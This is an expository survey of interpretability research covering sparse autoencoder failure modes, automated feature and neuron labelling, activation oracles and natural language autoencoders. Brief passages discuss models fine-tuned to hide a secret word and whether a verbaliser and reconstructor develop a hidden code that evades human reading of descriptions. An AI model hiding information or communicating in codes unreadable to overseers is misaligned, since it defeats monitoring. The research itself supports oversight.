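Widening a dictionary adds features and also changes existing ones. In one of Barez and colleagues' examples, a feature for "bank" usefully splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a feature can also split into detectors for particular tokens. Makelov and colleagues found a bad case of splitting in GPT-2 small, where SAEs divided concepts with only two possible values among many features that had no clear meaning. They also found the opposite problem, which they call occlusion. When two concepts both mattered to the task, the SAE tended to learn only the one with the slightly larger magnitude. Both problems also appeared in toy models, so they may not be specific to this task.

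In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs where both apply. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short". This happens because a feature for "short" activates instead, and its writing direction already contains some of the S direction. Anyone using the S feature to detect words starting with S would miss "short".

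A two-dimensional example shows why training favours this. Let (1, 0) stand for starting with S and (0, 1) for everything else about "short". Other S words give the activation (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). A dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two features for "short", with values that add up to 2. A dictionary of (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 needs only one, with a value of 1.41. Both rebuild every activation exactly, but the second has lower L0 and L1, even though its S feature is inactive on "short". The sparsity objective causes this failure, so more training data would not fix it.

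Researchers can detect absorption with a probe. They train it to recognize the general concept, then look for inputs where the probe responds strongly, the SAE feature for that concept does not, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent feature absorption. Their loss requires a small first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations alone, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. In the example, if the first part contains only the S feature, that feature also has to fire on "short" because no other is available. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) summarises the result as small parts that capture general concepts and large ones that add specifics.

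### A different dictionary from each seed

If an SAE discovered the model's own concepts, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same features. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only 30 percent of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose writing direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 would just pass, but in hundreds of dimensions a match this close is very unlikely to happen by chance. The average feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many recurred in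 almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

The unstable features contribute less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They fire on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to spelling or punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9 percent of them, compared with 11.3 percent of the stable ones.

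The unstable features point in different directions in different runs but cover much the same region of activation space, so they aren't random noise. Each run seems to describe that region with different axes. As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that recurred most. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

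Delisle and Tan found that the features with the largest effects recur less often between runs than features in general. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, they ranked features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. Only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 recurred in another run, compared with 47 to 63 percent of the whole dictionary.

The dominant direction is again the cause. Suppose it is (1, 0) and the activation is (2, 0). One feature along (1, 0) can reconstruct this with the value 2, but so can (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 together, each with the value √2, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK penalizes neither solution as long as both fit within k, so different runs learn different sets of partly aligned features. Ablating (1, −1)/√2 leaves (1, 1), whose second coordinate was 0 in the original activation, and this error makes the ablated feature seem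 important.

An L1 penalty does distinguish the two solutions, because the values sum to 2 in the first and 2.83 in the second. When Delisle and Tan added one to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 percent. For an SAE that is already trained, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any feature that aligns even slightly with the dominant direction. Across the whole dictionary, importance and recurrence had a weak positive correlation, which agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues. The reversal involves only about 1 percent of features, but someone looking for the most influential features would find those first.

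### Comparing with random baselines

Even a dictionary that recurs in every run could describe the text more than the model. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still obtained features with plausible automatic explanations. An untrained transformer has learned no concepts, but it still gives each token its own vector, so a feature can pick out a word or a group of words. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a concept during training. The appropriate control, as with the Othello probes, is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

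Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the dictionary vectors at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. Another fixed the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, trained the dictionary vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

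The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned. Across tens of thousands of features, that leaves much room for learning. With completely frozen dictionary vectors, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the variance explained was 0.58 compared with 0.85 for a trained SAE, so training the dictionary clearly helps. The benefit barely shows in the concept-detection test. Frozen vectors scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as trained ones, because with so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

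Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. The test puts Matryoshka SAEs at a particular disadvantage because the artificial features occur independently, so there are no general and specific concepts to sort into levels. But it shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance with largely wrong directions, and that rare concepts are the most likely to be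 missing.

SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, adds tests of concept detection, disentanglement and interpretability to the usual reconstruction scores. Delisle and Tan cite its finding that a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve the other scores. But the random baselines did very well on concept-detection and editing tests modelled on SAEBench's, so high scores on those tests are not enough to show that an SAE is good either. Korznikov and colleagues propose requiring any new design to beat their baselines by a wide margin. They criticize current evaluation methods rather than SAEs as such.

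### One set of features for a whole turn

Even a good dictionary produces too much output to read easily. With 100 active features per token, a 500-token reply has 50,000 nonzero feature values, many of them about spelling or syntax. Der and colleagues reduce this by averaging the activations over one turn of a conversation (the user's message or the assistant's reply) and training an ordinary SAE on the averages. For example, two tokens with activations (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), which keeps the component they share and cancels the one where they differ.

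A turn-averaged SAE trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 1.58 million turns, had 32,768 features, with 128 of them active at a time. In one example, the model states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits.

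*Circuits Updates* reports a comparison in which a language model preferred turn-averaged features to ordinary ones as a full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But when the model had to use the features to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary features, which often correspond to specific words in the text.

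Neither kind of SAE can replace the other. Der and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, so always outputting zero would score 1. The turn-averaged SAE scored 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, worse than outputting zero. An ordinary SAE scored 0.162 on tokens and 0.355 on averages. A nested version, which borrows the Matryoshka idea, trains half of the dictionary to reconstruct the average and the whole dictionary to reconstruct each token. It scored 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, almost as good as the SAE trained for each task, but it recovered the high-level descriptions less completely than the turn-averaged SAE did.

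## Naming features and neurons, and testing the names

The output of a sparse autoencoder is a list of numbers, perhaps 3.2 for feature 4,021 and zero for thousands of others, and nothing in the training gives feature 4,021 a name. A dictionary often has tens of thousands of features per layer, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. The usual procedure has four steps:

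1. Run the original model and the SAE over a large body of text, and record the feature's value at every token.
2. Collect the passages with the highest values, often with a few from lower in the range.
3. Show these passages to a second language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short description of what they share.
4. Score the description by how well it predicts the feature's values on new text.

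For the last step, a scoring model receives the description and some passages. There are three common versions of its task, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares their scores with human ones:

| Scoring method | What the scoring model has to do | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's value at each token | 0.60 |
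| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which matters when there are millions of labels to score. Detection checks whether the description picks out the right kind of text, and fuzzing checks whether it also picks out the right words. All three methods agree at most moderately well with human judgments.

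### Why a wrong label can score well

Bhalla and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that actually encoded beans and coffee beans, so strengthening it produced more mentions of coffee only some of the time. Such a mistake could arise if the passages that activate the feature most strongly all describe roasting coffee beans, because both "coffee" and "beans" would fit them. Scoring on random text may not separate the two labels, because most passages contain neither word and both labels correctly predict zero activation there. Only passages about espresso or jelly beans would expose the error, and a random sample contains few of those.

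The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also be unrepresentative. A feature might reach 10 on coffee beans but far more often have a value of 2 on lentils and seeds. An explainer that receives only the top twenty passages would miss the lentils and seeds. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that different datasets can also lead to inconsistent labels for one feature, and that a feature gets no label if no passage activates it.

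An explanation can also look right by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that interpretability methods can go wrong in a similar way, as the plausible labels from untrained transformers showed. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a label, one alternative is that it would score just as well on a different feature. Shuffling the labels among the features would test this.

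### Labels from what a feature writes

Even an accurate description of the inputs that activate a feature may leave out its effect on the model's output. For example, a feature in the toy model might have the reading direction (0, 1) and the writing direction (1, −1). It is most active when the second coordinate is large, which is also when token B scores highest, so an explainer would probably name it after B. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises A's score by 1, lowers B's by 1 and doesn't change C's, so someone who strengthened the feature to get more of B would make B less likely.

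Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to label features by their effects. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's writing direction instead of to an activation, and passes the top and bottom 50 tokens to the explainer. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text. TokenChange holds the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 short random texts, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. It therefore includes the effects of later layers, while VocabProj only measures how the direction aligns with the token rows.

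In one of their examples, a feature activated most strongly on sentences about business and financial competition, and it promoted words related to war. Neither the inputs nor the promoted words give a good label alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To compare the methods, they labelled SAE features and MLP neurons from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and two versions of Llama-3.1 8B, and gave each label two tests:

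- In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five gave a higher average value, by however little.
- In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fitted the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

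Labels from inputs generally did better on the input test and labels from outputs on the output test, by margins of up to 15 to 30 percent. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did better on both tests, improving on the best single method by 6 to 10 percent in each on Gemma-2. The one exception was the input test on Llama's neurons, where an input method that generates several candidate labels and keeps the one with the best simulation score stayed slightly ahead.

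The combined labels were still far from reliable. On the output test, the best scores were about 66 percent for residual-stream features and 45 to 50 percent for MLP features. Noise in the test may explain some of these failures, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy. They also cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlate negatively with an intervention-based score. So a high detection score is no reason to expect a feature to steer the model as its label suggests.

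Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma-2 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the VocabProj label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample leaves out every label that failed a test, so disagreement is probably more common across the whole dictionary.

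Output labels can also help find inputs that activate seemingly dead features. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29 percent of features never fired on the reference text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and these prompts activated 62 percent of the seemingly dead features in the residual stream, but only 9.1 percent in MLP layers. For most of the features that fired, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. This proves that the features can fire, but such an unusual input gives little idea of their usual role.

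Both output methods describe a feature by the tokens it promotes, so they are limited to what tokens can express. A feature that tracks position in a sentence, for example, has no obvious token to promote. VocabProj also works worst in early layers, as the logit lens does.

### Neurons as a feature space

Automated labelling began with neurons, and the early results are one reason researchers turned to dictionaries. In 2023, an OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7 percent of them counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The same year, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of its one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The most famous example of a hard-to-label neuron, found earlier in an image model, responded to both cat faces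 and the fronts of cars.

Most of this evidence concerns what makes a neuron fire. A neuron also has a fixed writing direction. In many current models, a neuron computes

value = SiLU(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

and adds value × w_out to the residual stream. The function SiLU(s) = s × sigmoid(s) is close to zero when s is very negative and close to s when it is large, so the first factor works as a gate. With w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, −1), w_out = (1, −1) and the toy activation (2, 1), the gate is about 1.76 and the second factor is −1. The value is −1.76, and the neuron adds (−1.76, 1.76), which raises B's score and lowers A's. Had the value been positive, it would have done the reverse. Researchers therefore often label the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

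If neurons had clear meanings, they would make convenient features, because they need no extra training and their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, leaving no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

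In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that the field had misread its early evidence. The claim deserves some weight because Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the circuit that first introduced superposition, in which an image model's car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. According to the essay, no later part of the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

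These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata believes that neurons grow offshoots during training. One began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The training history makes this link convincing. Without it, an ingenious rater could connect many pairs of meanings, and one would want to know how often the same rater connects random pairs. The count also depends on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on voyages in general and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

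The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits each MLP into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' neuron values to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. This partly answers the worry about labels drawn from the top of the activation range, because the model's predictions seem to depend mostly on the strong values.

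They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Another test replaced a neuron's strong values with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
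- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is the least impressive because random text is an easy comparison, and "coffee" and "beans" would both succeed on it. It is weaker still for neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 100 and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time on either kind of passage, the judge will flag about six passages out of every 100 and be wrong about five of them. The simulation result is better evidence because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also report that most neurons have one computational function, or one that matters far more than the others, but accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

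### One neuron, two unrelated inputs, one output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), both researchers at Anthropic, used the J-lens in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an existing automated label written from inputs leaves out the name.

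In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is compatible with the older findings, because a neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs and still add only one concept. The result also can't confirm Cammarata's 90 percent figure, which is a count of jobs. The J-lens can only show concepts that have a token, so a neuron that writes a signal only a later layer uses could be hard to interpret this way.

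Shone and Dunlap examined two other objections to neurons. The first is that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, as the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured would suggest. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They did usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

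A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron can serve as a first detector without training a classifier, but labelled examples of the concept are still worth having.

### Which texts and which models

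The neuron results may depend on the text that produced them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to help with novel situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The post also sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description that holds on a large sample of ordinary text could still fail on the rare inputs that worry safety researchers most.

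Architecture is the other concern, because the 92.2 percent figure comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 percent. In the dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the models also have far more neurons as they grow, so the number needed rose:

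| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 labels for one token, however good the labels are. Tools that trace which neurons matter for a particular output can shorten the list, as with Arora and colleagues' 100 neurons, but the sparsity of the whole network shortens it much less than one would expect from the percentages.

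Goodfire's own figure also looks less striking when the neurons are counted differently. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unknown whether this applies to Goodfire's model, because its router depends much less on which token it receives. These measurements concern how many neurons matter, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main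 function.

If that claim holds up, dictionaries trained on MLP outputs may be redundant. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises Cammarata's essay as finding that SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons. The residual stream is different because part of it comes from the token vector and the attention blocks rather than from neurons, and one cannot tell from the sum alone which neurons contributed to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that the stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do, and that superposition in both would cause too much interference. On that view, neurons without superposition would write into a stream whose directions still overlap, and reading the stream would still require a lens, a probe or a learned dictionary.

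## Translating an activation into sentences and back

Researchers label a neuron or an SAE feature once, and the label has to fit every text on which that neuron or feature is active. A translator instead writes a new description for each activation. The translator is a language model, usually a copy of the one under study, because a model that already computes with these activations may also be able to describe them.

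### Inserting an activation into another prompt

The simplest translators need no training. A chat model can summarise a message in its prompt. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) replace that message with an activation. They ask Llama-2-70B-Chat for a summary, put five placeholder tokens where the message would go, and overwrite their activations at layer 3 with the activation under study. The model then writes its summary as usual.

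Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, give the general procedure:

1. Run the model on a source text and record the activation x.
2. If needed, transform x with a function f, such as an affine map.
3. Run the same model, or another one, on a second prompt up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace one token's activation there with f(x), and let the model continue.

The second prompt determines what we can learn from the activation. For example, "The capital of X is", with the activation in place of X, tests whether the model can derive a capital city from the activation. The logit lens is the special case where f changes nothing and x goes straight to the last layer. For the tuned lens, f is the learned affine map.

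Ghandeharioun and colleagues prompted a model to describe the activation of the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander, perhaps because the early layers encoded little more than the word "Great". In twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the method did significantly better than trained probes on six and about as well on five.

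It is hard to tell how much of a description comes from the activation. In Chen and colleagues' example, "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may contain only "Mount Everest", and the rest may be a likely continuation. They therefore score each word by its probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it, keeping the preceding words the same. If "tourist" had a probability of 0.30 with the activation and 0.28 without it, its score would be only 0.02.

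This score does not distinguish facts contained in the activation from facts the translator retrieves after receiving it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the activation contained that information.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Training can make a translator better at reading activations. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and answers. The researchers know the answers because they wrote them into the prompt that produced the activations. For example, if the system prompt tells a model to be formal, the translator has to answer a question about the assistant's tone from the activations alone.

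Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a translator that answers questions of any kind. Their oracle adds the inserted activation v to the placeholder's own activation h after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

With h = (0, 3) and the toy activation v = (2, 1), the formula stretches v to length 3, which gives (2.68, 1.34), so h′ is (2.68, 4.34). This rescaling lets one oracle read activations from different layers, but it discards v's original length.

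The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a system prompt, from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the inserted activations, which need no labels

Training took 10 hours of H100 processor time for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. Some of the fine-tuned models produced hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had been fine-tuned on facts about invented people. Given only activations from a sentence with a person's name, the oracle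 answered correctly about 14 percent of the time for open models, compared with 5 percent for an untrained translator. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered correctly 35 percent of the time. The oracle's wrong answers showed no sign of doubt because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) also list invented details and vagueness among the main problems. They changed the training in four ways, including supplying activations from more layers. The oracles became noticeably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

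In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues question whether such translators reveal anything about the target model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the original text and a question, but no activation. It answered correctly 64 percent of the time on six kinds of facts, such as countries' currencies. A LatentQA translator that read the activations had the same accuracy, and Patchscopes reached 38 percent. These tests therefore could not show that a translator revealed anything beyond the input text.

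In a stricter test, only one of the two models had learned the answers, which were invented facts about invented people. When only the target had learned them, both kinds of translator scored zero. When only the translator had learned them, the "correct" answers appeared 12 to 50 percent of the time. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but they must all have come from the translator. Later results from Karvonen and colleagues are more encouraging, because they shuffled the facts so that a person's name gave no clue to them. Their oracles seem to recover some of the target's knowledge, though not much.

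### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by judging a description on whether another model can recover the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has an encoder, the verbaliser, which turns an activation x into a text z, and a decoder, the reconstructor, which turns z into an activation x̂.

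The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser keeps all the layers and receives x in place of one token's embedding, within a fixed prompt that asks for a description in four or five short pieces. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that x came from. It reads the description within another fixed prompt and applies a learned affine map to the activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that reading a description puts the model in a different region of activation space from reading the original text, and that the affine map carries the first region into the second.

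The two parts share one loss, averaged over many activations and sampled descriptions:

‖x − x̂‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) both become (0.89, 0.45). The training goes as follows:

1. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one.
2. Fine-tune the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
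3. Take new activations and sample several descriptions of each from the verbaliser.
4. Reward each description with −‖x − x̂‖², so that reinforcement learning makes the more useful ones more likely.
5. At the same time, train the reconstructor by ordinary regression to predict x from the sampled descriptions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, with a KL penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to its style after step 2.

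The first two steps are a warm start. Without them, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input embedding. Step 4 needs reinforcement learning because the verbaliser affects the loss only through the words it samples, and gradients cannot pass through sampling. Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

The researchers report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, as for SAEs. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models:

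| Target model | After the warm start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Typically 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8, lowest for Opus 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.38 | 0.71 after 1.5 days |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B (Lek and colleagues) | Not given | About 0.75 |

The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount.

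### Open-ended text and a fixed dictionary

SAEs and NLAs are both tested on how well they rebuild an activation from something simpler, which is a set of numbers for an SAE and text for an NLA. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explained about 85 percent of the variance on Gemma-2-2B, somewhat more than most NLAs, although the models and layers differ. These scores don't measure how much a reader learns. A reader can understand a paragraph immediately but needs labels to interpret a hundred feature strengths, even though the strengths can give exact amounts that are hard to convey in words.

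Text can also express combinations of concepts that have no entry in a dictionary. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker with English as a second language well before any Russian appeared. A dictionary might have separate features for Russian and for non-native speakers, which someone would then have to combine.

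An SAE's encoder computes only weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, so it can add little that isn't in the activation. The verbaliser, however, is a whole language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it could make inferences the target model never made, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence.

Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA does not need a question, so it is useful when an investigator does not yet know what to ask. A question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalisers to answer questions, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10 percent, and invented answers were harder to recognise than invented claims in unprompted descriptions.

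### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose a verbaliser writes "cat" whenever the activation is about dogs, and "dog" whenever it is about cats. If the reconstructor learns to swap the words back, it recovers every activation as well as before, but a person who reads the descriptions always gets the animal wrong. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no score can guarantee that the words have their usual meanings.

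In practice, the warm start and the KL penalty keep the descriptions in ordinary English. Some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. But a fluent description can still be false. Denamganaï cites an experiment that used the warm start to teach an NLA to make implausible claims. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

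Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, and a false detail can provide it. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the text. The name still indicates the right country and subject, so it may well bring the reconstruction closer to x.

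The reverse also happens, and a true statement can earn no reward. Lek and colleagues consider four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 or 4 with equal chance, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the lowest possible average error is

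2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Information that leaves μ unchanged is worth nothing to the reconstructor. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise from activations with the help of the description, and this does reward "horizontal". It kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it doesn't reward truth directly either.

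An NLA can also score well by repeating the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description. It explained 64 percent of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations, compared with about 80 percent for an NLA that read the activations at 12 positions. A verbaliser could therefore achieve much of a good score by recovering the recent words, without describing how the model processed them. Their standard NLA copied only 2.8 consecutive tokens on average, so it did not rely on long quotations.

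### Tests of what the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions grew more informative with training in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain, such as the user's occupation. Scores rose for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6's NLA went from 83 to 86 percent on classifying texts. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that an NLA improves with training but not that it is needed for these tasks.

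To check for a hidden code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor, the researchers shuffled the pieces of each description, paraphrased it or translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. Denamganaï also tested this by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser. It did no worse than the original reconstructor on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that training together had produced some conventions specific to that pair.

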